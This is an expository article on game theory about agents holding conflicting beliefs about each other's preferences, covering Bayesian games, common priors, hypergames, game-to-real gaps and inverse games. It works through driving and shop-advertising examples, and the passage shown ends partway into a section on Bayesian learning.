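# Conflicting beliefs between agents that plan around each other's preferences

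## What does it mean for two agents to hold conflicting beliefs about each other?

Many decisions depend on what someone else is about to do. A driver joining a motorway has to judge whether the car already in the lane will slow down. A firm setting a price has to guess what its competitor will charge, and a robot handing tools to a mechanic has to estimate which tool the mechanic wants next. The agent making the decision, called the planner, usually cannot see the other agent's choice in time, so it predicts that choice from what it believes the other agent wants and knows. The other agent, called the modelled agent, is often predicting the planner's choice in the same way.

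A belief mismatch occurs when one agent is wrong about another's preferences or beliefs. This differs from a conflict of interest, which can exist even when both agents understand each other correctly. Two chess players, for example, want opposite things and both know it. A mismatch can also arise between agents who want the same thing. Two friends separated in a railway station will fail to meet if one goes to the clock, expecting to find the other there, while the other heads for the café.

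### Planning by prediction

The planner first works out the modelled agent's best response, meaning the action that does best for that agent given what it expects everyone else to do. The planner then picks whichever of its own actions does best against that prediction. It uses the other agent's preferences only in the first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that, for a planner, other people's utilities are just information which, together with beliefs about how rational those people are, helps to predict their actions.

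B's best response depends on what B expects A to do, and A's action depends on what A expects of B, so the reasoning is circular. Game theorists usually address this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. This doesn't always determine what the agents will do, because many games have several equilibria. The two friends have one at the clock and another at the café, and their preferences give them no reason to choose one over the other.

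Agents can also avoid this circularity by moving in turn. In the leader-follower model, which economists call a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action and the follower sees it before moving. For each available action a, the leader works out the follower's best response r(a), then chooses the a that gives the leader the highest payoff given that response. Only the leader has to predict, because the follower reacts to a move it has already seen. If the leader is wrong about the follower's preferences, it will compute the wrong r(a) and may commit to a bad plan.

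### Types, and beliefs about beliefs

Until the 1960s, game theorists mostly studied situations in which every player knew every other player's payoffs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist John Harsanyi (1967) considered this a serious gap and explained why it had lasted. If two players do not know each other's payoffs, player 1's choice depends on what he expects player 2's payoffs to be, which Harsanyi called a first-order expectation. It also depends on what he thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, a second-order expectation, and so on through an endless series of higher-order expectations. With n players, each has to form n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones.

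In what is now standard terminology, a belief is a probability distribution over another agent's possible types, and a second-order belief is a belief about what another agent believes. Types are the core of Harsanyi's solution. An agent's type includes everything private to it that shapes its behaviour, above all its preferences but also its information about everyone else. In Harsanyi's example of two firms competing on price, a firm's type consists of its costs, its financial resources and how much it has found out about its rival.

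Harsanyi then added an imaginary lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a type for each player from a joint distribution p that all of them know, and each player sees only its own draw. Ignorance about who one's opponent is thereby becomes ignorance about a move that chance has made, and game theory already had tools for that. The endless tower of expectations no longer needs separate treatment, because the distribution p generates all of it. An agent A of type tA believes that B has type tB with probability

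p(tB | tA) = p(tA, tB) / p(tA).

B can use the same formula to work out its beliefs about A. Since A also knows p, A can work out what each possible type of B would believe about A, what each would believe about A's beliefs, and so on, to any level.

This construction is a Bayesian game. A strategy specifies an action for each type the player might be. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type's action is a best response to the other players' strategies, given that type's beliefs about those players. The framework can also represent uncertainty about which actions are available. If A does not know whether B can take some action, the modeller can treat it as available but give it a payoff so low that B would never choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that work on Bayesian games conventionally assumes that all players choose optimally, so a planner who learned another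 player's payoffs would have no further doubt about which choices that player might rationally make. Harsanyi's formalism does not require this assumption, and real partners do not always choose optimally.

### The common prior, and why open disagreement is puzzling

The lottery works only if everyone's beliefs come from a single distribution p. Harsanyi's condition is that each player's subjective belief about the others must equal the conditional probability under p, given that player's type. He called sets of beliefs that meet this condition consistent, and recognised that some do not. Economists now call the requirement the common prior assumption, under which agents start from one shared distribution and differ only in the information they have received since.

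A modeller does not have to assume a common prior, meaning a single distribution from which all the players' beliefs could have come. Liu (2026), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players*, describes the alternative of assigning beliefs directly to each player at the stage when it already knows its own type. Those beliefs may not be consistent with any common prior. Most theorists have nonetheless kept the assumption, and Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why. Economists are happy to let tastes differ between people without explanation, and standard expected utility theory treats each person's probabilities as equally personal, yet hardly any economists let probabilities differ in the same way.

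Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, so their beliefs about the event cannot conflict. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

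The proof starts with the smallest set of circumstances that A and B commonly know to contain the truth. This set divides into pieces, one for each body of information A might have received. A must assign the event the same probability, *a*, in every piece, because otherwise A's probability would not be common knowledge. A's prior probability for the event given the whole set is a weighted average over the pieces, so it is also *a*. By the same reasoning, B's prior probability for the event given that set is *b*, the probability B now assigns. A and B share a prior, so *a* equals *b*.

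In the motorway example, A thinks B, the driver in the lane, is probably in no hurry, but B is late for a flight. If they share a common prior, they can disagree at first because B has information that A lacks, but they cannot keep disagreeing once both opinions are common knowledge. If it were common knowledge that B is sure of being in a hurry, A would have to be sure of it too.

People seem to disagree openly and for a long time, and Morris argued from this against common priors, since an assumption that rules out something so ordinary is bound to miss important features of the world. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, thinks this argument is hasty, because Aumann's proof uses premises that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. The agents must commonly know which prior they share, and that each of them updates it by the ordinary rule of conditional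 probability. They must also commonly know that nobody updates on a falsehood, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman constructs examples in which two agents share a prior and update correctly on true information, but one of these facts is not common knowledge. In these examples, the agents' probabilities are common knowledge and still differ.

So lasting disagreement does not refute a common prior, but whether there is any positive reason to believe in one is disputed. Hanson (2006) reports that Aumann thought rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, and that critics, including Morris, did not find this compelling. For two strangers on a road, or two machines built by different companies, a common prior seems more like a modelling convenience than a fact about the agents.

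A common prior also restricts agents' beliefs surprisingly little. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considers an asset that is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner puts probability 2/3 on the low value and so expects 4/3, while a buyer puts probability 1/3 on it and expects 5/3. Both would gladly trade at 3/2, and each knows that the other would. Their priors differ in this model. Yet for any finite number N, Lipman can construct a second model in which the agents have a common prior but different information, and in which their beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to level N are the same as in the first. The second model does not preserve common knowledge, which involves infinitely many levels. At finite levels, the common prior requires only that the agents agree about which states of the world are possible.

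### Three ways to be wrong about a partner

The simplest mistake is about preferences. Suppose A thinks B is probably patient when B is in a hurry. A has considered the right possibilities but given too little probability to the one that is true in this case.

An agent can also be wrong about what the other believes. B may know what A wants and still misjudge what A thinks B wants. This can happen in driving, bargaining and teamwork, since people rarely say what they believe about each other. The error is easy to overlook because an agent that knows what it wants tends to assume that others can tell.

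The remaining mistake is to leave the other agent's actual type out of the hypothesis set, the types a planner considers possible for that agent. Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025) build this mistake into a betting game in *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity*. Every player sees the same public record of past outcomes, and one of them privately holds a longer record. The others are unaware that a better-informed player exists, rather than merely thinking one unlikely. Each of them plays the game it perceives, while the informed player anticipates their bets and chooses a best response.

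Lipman's result shows that agents with a common prior can misjudge each other's preferences or beliefs at any finite level if they have received different information. A missing type, where one agent gives zero probability to what another agent actually is, deserves separate treatment. Most models with a common prior rule this out by also assuming that the true state of the world has positive probability under that prior. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot correct a missing type, because it never raises a probability of zero.

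### A merging game

A small game shows how these errors combine. Two drivers, A and B, are heading for the same gap in traffic, and each must choose at the same moment whether to Go or Wait. B is either patient or hurried, and only B knows which.

| What happens | A's payoff | Patient B's payoff | Hurried B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A goes | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Only B goes | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Both wait | −4 | −4 | −8 |
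| Both go | −40 | −40 | −40 |

Whichever type B is, each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. This gives two pure-strategy equilibria, one with A in front and one with B in front, and the drivers need some way to choose between them. Suppose that, by convention, the driver who loses more by going second goes first. A loses 2 by going second, a hurried B loses 6, and a patient B gains 1. So A expects a patient B to wait and a hurried B to go.

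Let q be the probability A puts on "patient". If A goes, it gets 0 against a patient B and −40 against a hurried one, an average of −40(1 − q). If A waits, it gets −4 against a patient B, because then both are waiting, and −2 against a hurried one, an average of −4q − 2(1 − q), or −2 − 2q. Going is better when

−40 + 40q > −2 − 2q, that is, when q > 38/42, about 0.905.

A should be very confident that B is patient before going first, because wrongly going is much worse than wrongly waiting. Going in front of a hurried B leaves A 38 worse off than waiting, while waiting for a patient B leaves A 4 worse off than going. A should therefore wait even if it thinks B is nine times as likely to be patient as hurried.

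Now suppose A is wrong about B. B is in a hurry, but A has seen it leave a generous gap and assigns a probability of 0.95 to B being patient. A goes, which is the right decision at that probability. B knows it is in a hurry and assumes A can tell. Under the convention, a hurried driver goes first, so B expects A to wait, and goes. They collide and each loses 40, even though both reasoned soundly from what they believed.

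The opposite mistake produces a deadlock. B is patient, but A thinks B is in a hurry, so A waits. B assumes A knows that B is patient, so B expects A to go and waits too, and each loses 4.

A misread B's preferences in both cases, but the accident also required B to be mistaken about A's belief. Suppose the hurried B had known that A took it for patient. It would have expected A to go, so it would have waited and lost 6 instead of 40. In fact, a hurried B should wait whenever it thinks the probability that A will go is above 8/42, or about 0.19. The full set of combinations shows more clearly how each mistake contributes.

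| B really is | A takes B for | B thinks A takes it for | A, B choose | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Patient | Patient | Go, Wait | 0, 0 |
| Patient | Patient | Hurried | Go, Go | −40, −40 |
| Patient | Hurried | Patient | Wait, Wait | −4, −4 |
| Patient | Hurried | Hurried | Wait, Go | −2, −1 |
| Hurried | Hurried | Hurried | Wait, Go | −2, 0 |
| Hurried | Hurried | Patient | Wait, Wait | −4, −8 |
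| Hurried | Patient | Hurried | Go, Go | −40, −40 |
| Hurried | Patient | Patient | Go, Wait | 0, −6 |

The drivers fail to coordinate in exactly the four rows where B is wrong about A's belief. In two of those rows, A is right about B's preferences, but the drivers still collide or deadlock. When A is wrong about B's preferences and B knows it, the worst outcome is that the wrong car goes first. This split depends on both types of B having the same best responses, and in other games a mistake about preferences can do serious damage on its own. Still, the example shows that inferring preferences is only part of the problem.

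None of this requires the drivers to have different priors. Suppose half of all Bs are hurried, A reads a driver's mood correctly 96 times in 100, and everybody knows both figures. An A that reads "patient" then puts 0.96 on patient and goes, while one that reads "hurried" waits. A hurried B puts only 0.04 on A having misread it, well under its limit of 0.19, and goes. A patient B expects A to go and waits. This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium with a common prior, yet one merge in fifty ends in a crash and another one in fifty in a deadlock. The drivers in each crash do hold conflicting beliefs, but the conflict comes from a chance misreading that both had rightly thought improbable.

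A simpler rule, under which A always goes first and B always waits, would avoid every crash and is also an equilibrium. Hurried drivers would then lose 6 every time, making the average joint loss 3 per merge, compared with 2.72 under the convention. The advantage of planning around preferences is therefore small, and it disappears once A misreads more than 2 drivers in 43, a little under 5%. The payoffs are invented, so the exact figure doesn't apply to real roads. But a plan that responds to what the other agent wants can do worse than one that ignores it if the agent misreads those wants too often.

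A could also turn the merge into a leader-follower game by moving visibly into the gap before B has to decide. Either type of B would then wait, so A would not need to know which type it was facing.

That works on any B in A's hypothesis set, but not on a driver who is looking at a phone and will go regardless. Such a driver may be patient, and A may be right about their preferences. But if more than 4 in 42 of the drivers who seem patient have not noticed A, then A should wait, however sure it is of their patience. If A considers only patient and hurried drivers, it will never make that calculation. Committing first does not protect A either, because this driver does not see the commitment.

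## What happens when each agent plans in a different game?

A driver who never considers that other drivers might be looking at their phones is planning in a game that leaves out a real possibility. Harsanyi's method would put all the drivers in a single larger game that includes inattentive drivers as a possible type, and everyone would know the possible types. The alternative is to let each agent keep its own version of the game, mistakes included, and work out what happens when they all act on their versions at once.

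### Hypergames

In 1977, P. G. Bennett proposed the hypergame, a model that contains one perceived game for each player. A perceived game lists who the player thinks is involved, which actions it thinks each of them has, and how it thinks each of them ranks the outcomes. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont explain in *Hypergame Theory* (2015) that a player may misjudge what the others want, overlook something they can do, or fail to notice that somebody else is playing.

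Bennett wanted a model that fitted real disputes, and *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979) tried it on a case from the oil shipping business. The model is appealing partly because it can explain decisions that seem foolish. A player may think an opponent has blundered when the opponent has made the best choice available in the game it perceived.

*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates the idea with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player, B, does not know that scissors is allowed. Paper beats rock and draws with paper, so B sees no way for paper to lose and plays it. The outcome depends on how much each player knows about the other's view of the game, and hypergame theorists divide this knowledge into levels.

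At level 0, everyone perceives the same game, as in ordinary game theory. At level 1, the players perceive different games but don't realise it. Suppose two players, A and B, play rock-paper-scissors, but B doesn't know about scissors and so always plays paper. A knows about scissors and assumes that B does too, so A picks each action a third of the time. A then wins, draws and loses equally often, and so gains nothing from understanding the game better than B.

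At level 2, at least one player knows that the perceived games differ. If A has noticed B's ignorance, A plays scissors and wins every time. This outcome did not exist in B's perceived game, so hypergame theorists call it a strategic surprise. Trencsenyi and colleagues compare the example to a well-known hypergame analysis of the fall of France in 1940.

At level 3, some player knows that another has noticed a difference. Suppose B has secretly learned about scissors, and knows that A thinks B hasn't. B then expects A to play scissors, and plays rock. The levels could continue indefinitely, but Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at three because people seldom reason further than that. In the 44 studies they reviewed, practical applications often simplified or flattened the hierarchy.

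A hypergame can be translated back into Harsanyi's framework by treating each perceived game as a type. The B who has never heard of scissors becomes a type that is certain its opponent has only two actions. The opponent's actual type is missing from B's hypothesis set, which rules out the usual kind of common prior, and this can change the analysis. Teneketzis and Castanon (1987), in *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*, gave two players different models of the same game and found that the resulting game had different properties from the corresponding Bayesian game.

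The Nash equilibrium also needs adjusting, because the agents are no longer planning in a single game. Trencsenyi (2025) distinguishes two versions in *Hypergame Rationalisability*. In a strong hypergame equilibrium, the players' combined actions form a Nash equilibrium in every perceived game. All the players see what they expected, so the outcome doesn't reveal that they misunderstand each other. In a weak hypergame equilibrium, each player's action is part of some equilibrium of its own perceived game, but the combined actions need not be an equilibrium in any player's game. The crashes in the merging game are weak equilibria, because A's perceived game has an equilibrium where A goes and B waits, and B's has one where B goes and A waits.

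### Measuring the cost of the mismatch

Hypergame analysts usually rank outcomes instead of assigning them numbers, because exact values are hard to determine in a real conflict. A ranking can show that a player will be disappointed, but not by how much. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the disappointment. It focuses on agents that must plan well in advance and have little chance to revise, such as an autonomous racing car whose overtaking policy has to be ready before race day.

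Each agent i has a conjectured game, meaning the game it believes it is in, with a cost function for every player. It knows its own cost function but may be wrong about the others'. The agent solves this game for a Nash equilibrium, which gives it a predicted action for everybody, written u^(i). It then carries out its own part of the prediction. The other agents do the same with theirs, and the result is a combination of actions u° that perhaps none of them predicted. The game-to-real gap for agent i is the cost it actually bears minus the cost it predicted:

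J_i(u°) − J_i(u^(i)).

A positive gap means that the agent did worse than it expected. A negative one means that it did better.

Ferguson and colleagues study the gap in network games, where each player chooses how much to do and the players' choices affect one another through a web of links. In the simplest version, player i chooses a number u_i and has the cost

J_i = u_i²/2 − u_i (Σ_j P_ij u_j + e_i).

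Player i's payoff is the return on its action u_i minus u_i²/2. The return depends on the other players' actions, weighted by the link strengths P_ij in the matrix P, and on an outside incentive e_i, which Ferguson and colleagues call a shock.

They prove two propositions about this class of games. The first is that for any δ above zero, however small, and any number M, however large, there is a network in which any two players' beliefs about the shocks differ by at most δ, yet every player's gap is larger than M. The second is the same result for disagreements over the link strengths.

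Networks with strong feedback are most at risk. In a ring of players where each responds to the one before with a link strength just below 1, an increase by one player leads to an almost equal increase by the next, and so on until most of the original change returns to where it started and goes round again. Small changes therefore build up over many laps. A small σ_min(I − P) is a sign of this risk. Here I is the identity matrix, and σ_min(I − P) is the smallest singular value of I − P, which is the smallest factor by which that matrix can stretch any vector. The upper bound that Ferguson and colleagues derive for the gap from mistaken shocks grows with 1/σ_min(I − P)², so halving σ_min(I − P) quadruples the bound.

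### How large is "arbitrarily large"?

Two players are enough to see what these results mean in practice. Suppose two neighbouring shops are deciding how much to advertise. Each shop's advertising brings people to the street, so it also makes the other's advertising more worthwhile. Shop i's cost is

u_i²/2 − u_i (r u_j + e_i),

where r is the strength of the link between them and e_i is the shop's own demand. The true demands are e = (1, 1). Shop 1 knows this and assumes that shop 2 does too. Shop 2 knows its own demand but wrongly believes that e_1 is 0.9.

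Each shop does best by setting u_i = r u_j + e_i. Solving the two equations together gives

u_i = (e_i + r e_j) / (1 − r²).

With r = 0.9, shop 1 expects both shops to choose 10, which gives it a predicted cost of −50, or a profit of 50. Shop 2 puts 0.9 into the formula instead of 1 and chooses 1.81/0.19, or about 9.53. Shop 1's gap is its own action times the link strength times the shortfall in shop 2's action: 10 × 0.9 × 0.474 ≈ 4.3.

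With r = 0.99, the feedback is stronger. Shop 1 now expects both to choose 100, while shop 2 chooses about 95.03. The gap is about 493, more than a hundred times larger, although shop 2's mistake is the same size.

But shop 1's predicted profit has also risen a hundredfold, from 50 to 5,000. As a share of that profit, the gap has grown only from 8.5% to 9.9%, and it never exceeds 10% as r approaches 1. Shop 2 was wrong about shop 1's demand by 10%, and shop 1 earns up to 10% less than it expected, which does not seem catastrophic.

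The constructions in Ferguson and colleagues' proofs behave similarly. For the first proposition, they arrange three players in a ring, each of whom knows its own shock and overestimates the other two. Suppose each player's shock is 0.9 and each thinks the other two shocks are 1. When the link strength rises from 0.9 to 0.99, each player's gap grows from about 0.6 to 6.4, but as a share of predicted profit it falls from 1.3% to under 0.2%.

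The printed proof of the second proposition keeps the disagreement about the links fixed and multiplies all the shocks by a growing factor. That enlarges the gap and the predicted profit at the same rate, much as switching from pounds to pence would. The proof also computes the gap for only one of the three players, though the proposition covers all three. With the shocks it uses, the other two players' gaps are zero. Giving all three players the same positive shock fixes this.

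"Arbitrarily large" therefore means that the gap has no fixed limit in absolute terms, whatever fixed limit is placed on the players' disagreement. Absolute amounts can matter, for instance to a shop that has already borrowed against its expected profit, but they are little help in judging whether a plan has failed.

But relative gaps can also grow without limit if the shocks pull in opposite directions. Suppose shop 2's true demand is −1, so it would rather not advertise, and everything else stays the same. Shop 1 wants to advertise more and shop 2 wants to advertise less, and these pressures almost cancel in the equilibrium that shop 1 predicts. Shop 2's small mistake upsets that balance, which makes the relative gap large.

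| Link strength r | True demands | Shop 1's predicted cost | Shop 1's actual cost | Gap | Gap relative to predicted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (1, 1) | −50 | −45.7 | 4.3 | 8.5% |
| 0.99 | (1, 1) | −5,000 | −4,507 | 493 | 9.9% |
| 0.9 | (1, −1) | −0.14 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 162% |
| 0.99 | (1, −1) | −0.13 | 2.35 | 2.47 | 1,960% |

In the last two rows, shop 1 expects a small profit but makes a loss, even though the gaps between expected and actual profit are smaller in absolute terms than in the first two rows. A plan is most vulnerable to a partner's mistake when it relies on strong opposing effects cancelling out.

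A gap also differs from the loss that better prediction would have avoided. With r = 0.9 and demands of (1, 1), if shop 1 had known that shop 2 would choose 9.53, it would have chosen 9.57 instead of 10 and done about 0.09 better. It could not have avoided the other 4.2 or so of its gap, because shop 2 was always going to advertise less than shop 1 expected. Shop 2, which made the mistake, expected shop 1 to choose 9.47. Shop 1 chose 10, so shop 2 did better than it predicted, with a gap of −4.5. Shop 2 did only about 0.11 worse than if it had chosen the best response to shop 1's actual choice. An agent can therefore do better than it predicted even when its own mistake makes its partner do worse than the partner predicted.

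### Whose beliefs matter most?

An agent that can't easily check all its beliefs may do better to start with those about a player other than the most influential one in the network, as an example from Ferguson and colleagues shows. Of the ten players in the example, player 5 has the highest Bonacich centrality, a standard measure that counts the direct and indirect routes connecting a player to the rest. Player 4 believes that a shock is 2, while everyone else believes it is 1. Player 4's gap is 3.11 when the mistake concerns player 5 and 3.78 when it concerns player 3, who is less central.

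The gap depends on how the mistaken belief affects the players whose actions matter to player 4, which is not the same as overall influence. Two players can also disappoint each other by disagreeing about a third, even if they understand each other perfectly. A delivery firm and a warehouse may know each other's business well and still plan badly together because they forecast a customer's orders differently.

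To see how often such gaps arise, Ferguson and colleagues also simulated randomly generated networks. The more the players disagreed, the more widely their actual costs spread above and below their predictions. When they disagreed only about link strengths, larger disagreements made it somewhat more likely that a player would do better than expected. When they also disagreed about the shocks, the trend reversed, and Ferguson and colleagues have no simple explanation for this. The simulations began from networks with a largest singular value of 0.75, which keeps σ_min(I − P) at 0.25 or above, so they cover moderate feedback but leave the most fragile networks largely untested.

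### Inferring who believes what

An outside observer of the two shops sees what they do and has to work out what they want. Researchers call this an inverse game, and most methods for solving it assume that the agents know one another's objectives, even though the observer does not.

When r = 0.9 and both demands are 1, the observer sees shop 1 choose 10 and shop 2 choose 9.53. On this assumption that each shop is responding correctly to the other, the observer infers that e_1 is 10 − 0.9 × 9.53, or 1.43, and e_2 is 9.53 − 0.9 × 10, or 0.53. These values fit the observed behaviour exactly, but both should be 1, because the observer has mistaken a false belief for a difference in preferences. If somebody then corrected shop 2's belief, shop 2 would raise its advertising to 10, and the observer would be unable to explain the change.

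*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) drops the assumption of shared knowledge. In the paper's model, each agent knows its own objective and has an estimate of everyone else's. It solves the game that those estimates define and carries out only its own actions from the solution, as in a conjectured game. The observer tries to infer every agent's objective and every agent's estimates of the others' objectives, so with two agents there are four things to infer instead of two.

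The name can be confusing because a level-2 game in this sense corresponds to a level-1 hypergame. Each agent solves its own game as though everyone else were solving the same one. The model cannot represent an agent that knows its partner has misread it, such as the hurried driver who waits because it knows the other driver thinks it is patient.

### How wrong is an observer who assumes shared knowledge?

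Khan and colleagues derive bounds on the observer's error for linear-quadratic games, in which positions change linearly with the agents' actions and costs are quadratic. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between the actions the observer's model predicts and the actions the agents take. Let M_i be the matrix of equilibrium conditions for the game that agent i believes it is in, and let z_i be agent i's solution to that game. Let M* be the matrix for the game with everybody's true objectives. If the observer picks the best explanation that assumes shared knowledge, its error is at most

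½ Σ_i [ σ_max(M_i − M*) / σ_min(M*) × |z_i| ]²,

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values. The numerator measures how far each agent's game is from the true one, and the bound falls to zero if all the agents have the true game in mind. The denominator plays the same part as σ_min(I − P) in the network games, since a system that amplifies small changes also amplifies the observer's possible error.

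They also give a lower bound,

½ Σ_i [ |E_i (M_i − M̌) z_i| / σ_max(M̌) ]².

Here M̌ is a kind of average of the agents' games (the inverse of the average of their inverses), and E_i selects the part that concerns agent i's own actions. Khan and colleagues take this to mean that an observer who assumes shared knowledge must make a larger error when the agents' games differ more.

Disagreement often makes the observer's model fit badly, but it doesn't have to, so a good fit doesn't prove that the agents understand each other. The paper's proof compares the agents' solutions with an average solution, as if one shared game had to come close to all of them in full. But the observer's error counts only the actions each agent takes itself, and a shared game can reproduce those while getting the rest of their solutions wrong. This happened with the shops, where the error was exactly zero, and it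 can also happen in a linear-quadratic game with a single move.

In experiments with two-player linear-quadratic games, the observer who assumed shared knowledge did much worse as the agents' estimates moved apart, while the level-2 observer still performed well. Some advantage was inevitable, because every explanation with shared knowledge is also a level-2 explanation in which the agents happen to agree. The best level-2 explanation can therefore never fit worse. A better fit matters less than whether the explanation finds the beliefs that the agents actually hold.

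Finding them is difficult even in these simple games, because the observer's error is not a convex function of the beliefs it is trying to infer. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point. In a two-player example from Khan and colleagues, one candidate explanation has an error of 0.061 and another has an error of 0.603. If the error were convex, the explanation halfway between them would have an error of at most 0.332, the average of the two, but its actual error is 0.404. Their algorithm moves downhill, so it may settle on an explanation that is better than its neighbours but still wrong.

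### The lane-change study

Khan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated road with two lanes, each 2 metres wide. Two cars want to drive in the same lane. Car 1 is already in it and car 2 has to move across. Each car plans 1.5 seconds ahead and replans every 0.3 seconds, keeping at least 2 metres between itself and where it expects the other car to be. The cars never revise their beliefs about which lane the other wants, so a wrong belief lasts for the whole 15-second simulation.

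The researchers ran 64 simulations with different combinations of these beliefs. When both cars were right about each other, car 2 changed lanes without trouble. Moderate errors often didn't change the result, though some of the successful lane changes involved aggressive manoeuvres. With larger errors, the cars often reached a deadlock in which neither made room for the other. With errors between these sizes, some pairs got stuck at first but resolved the deadlock later.

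The simulations show that mistaken beliefs alone can produce all these outcomes, since both cars wanted the same thing throughout. They do not measure how common such outcomes would be in traffic, because the researchers chose the range of errors, and real drivers would probably change their minds about a car that kept behaving unexpectedly.

An observer then tried to explain one of the deadlocks from noisy measurements of the cars' positions, updating its explanation as the cars moved. At first it wrongly inferred that each car thought the other was aiming for the middle of the road, which would account for the deadlock. The algorithm starts its search with every estimate set to the middle of the road, so the cars' early behaviour gave little reason to change them. Khan and colleagues note that several explanations can fit equally well locally, as the non-convexity result would suggest.

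The observer's estimates improved once car 2 began to change lanes. It quickly found the correct value for car 2's mistaken belief about car 1. It also worked out that car 1 thought car 2 preferred the other lane, but it never found the exact position car 1 thought car 2 preferred. By then the cars had moved apart, and car 1 would have driven the same way whatever it thought car 2 wanted.

An observer can learn about a belief only from behaviour that depends on it. Better sensors or more computing power would not have helped with car 1. The method that assumed shared knowledge also eventually found the right target lane for both cars, but it could not represent the misunderstanding that had delayed them.

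Trencsenyi deals with this ambiguity by looking for every explanation instead of the single best one. His program takes an observed outcome, generates all the perceived games that include the players' actions, and keeps the combinations in which the outcome counts as an equilibrium. He tests it on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two self-interested players who understand these payoffs will both defect, but Trencsenyi shows that mutual cooperation can be rational for players who perceive the payoffs differently because they also care about each other's success. The program returns a set of possible beliefs but doesn't identify which ones the players held.

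### When does a mismatch do no harm?

The prisoner's dilemma also illustrates the simplest case in which a mistaken belief doesn't matter. A player who cares only about its own payoff does better by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Game theorists call such an action dominant, and a player who has one will choose it whatever it believes about the other player.

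The belief can still affect what the player expects. Suppose A defects, believing that B is generous and will cooperate. A expects 5 points but gets 1 because B also defects. A could not have done better, since cooperating would have earned it 0. If both players have dominant actions, the outcome is the same under every combination of beliefs.

When only A has a dominant action, B's mistaken beliefs about A can still cause harm. But B only needs to identify the action A will take, and B can do this while being quite wrong about how A ranks the remaining outcomes. More generally, a planner can misjudge a partner's preferences without harm if the partner would act the same way under the preferences the planner imagines.

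An agent can be wrong about the scale of another's payoffs and still predict its behaviour correctly. If all of a shop's costs and profits doubled, for example, its best choice would stay the same. *Different Types of Misperception regarding Benevolence* (Kawabe and Kobayashi, 2010) finds something similar among players who care about each other's welfare. It distinguishes mistakes about what gives the other player private satisfaction from mistakes about how benevolent that player is. In the paper's model, a mistake about benevolence only changes the units, so in many applications the planner can ignore it.

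When an agent chooses between a few distinct actions, a small error in its beliefs may also leave its choice unchanged. In the merging game, A goes first whether it puts the probability that B is patient at 0.92 or 0.99. The shops, however, can vary their advertising continuously, so any error about e_1 changes what shop 2 does. A small error still costs shop 2 little, because its loss, compared with responding perfectly to its neighbour, grows with the square of the error. A mistake one tenth the size costs it one hundredth as much. Shop 1's gap shrinks only to one tenth, so a small mistake can matter more to an agent's partner than to the agent itself.

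Both agents can even be better off when they misunderstand each other. Suppose r = 0.9, both true demands are 1, and each shop overestimates the other's demand as 1.1. Each then chooses about 10.47 instead of 10 and makes a profit of about 54.4. This is slightly less than the 54.8 it expected, but more than the 50 it would have made if they had understood each other. Advertising by one shop benefits the other, but neither considers this when deciding how much to spend, so with accurate beliefs both advertise too little. Overestimating each other's demand makes them advertise more, which partly corrects the problem. So a positive gap does not prove that the agents would have done better with correct beliefs.

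Whether a mismatch is harmless depends on the situation as well as the belief. After the two cars in the lane-change study separated, car 1's mistaken belief about where car 2 wanted to drive no longer affected what either car did, so nobody could have detected the mistake from car 1's driving at that point. If the cars came alongside each other again, the same belief could cause another deadlock.

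## Can watching each other correct the beliefs?

The cars in the lane-change study never updated their beliefs during the simulation, however oddly the other car behaved. Most agents can update theirs, because actions are evidence of preferences. For example, a driver who keeps making room for others is probably not in a hurry. Whether such evidence removes a mismatch depends on which types the planner initially considered and what it observes.

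### Updating beliefs

A planner can learn from another agent's behaviour with Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each type in its hypothesis set. Each time the modelled agent acts, the planner multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have acted that way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(type | action) = P(type) × P(action | type) / Σ P(type′) × P(action | type′),

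where the sum runs over all the types in the set.

Suppose A meets the same driver, B, at a junction every morning. A considers two types: a patient driver, who slows to let A in 90% of the time, and a hurried one, who does so 30% of the time. Each time B slows, A's odds on "patient" triple, because 0.9/0.3 = 3. Each time B doesn't slow, they fall to a seventh of their previous value, because 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. If B is patient and slows at nine of the first ten meetings, A's odds go from even to 3⁹/7, or about 2,800 to 1.

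### When predictions become accurate

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this kind of learning works under quite general conditions. Their players repeat the same game forever and see everything the others do. Each player knows its own payoffs, holds beliefs about the others' strategies, and always follows the best plan given those beliefs. The crucial condition is absolute continuity, which *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) explains as the requirement that a player's beliefs give positive probability to any event that has a positive chance of happening.

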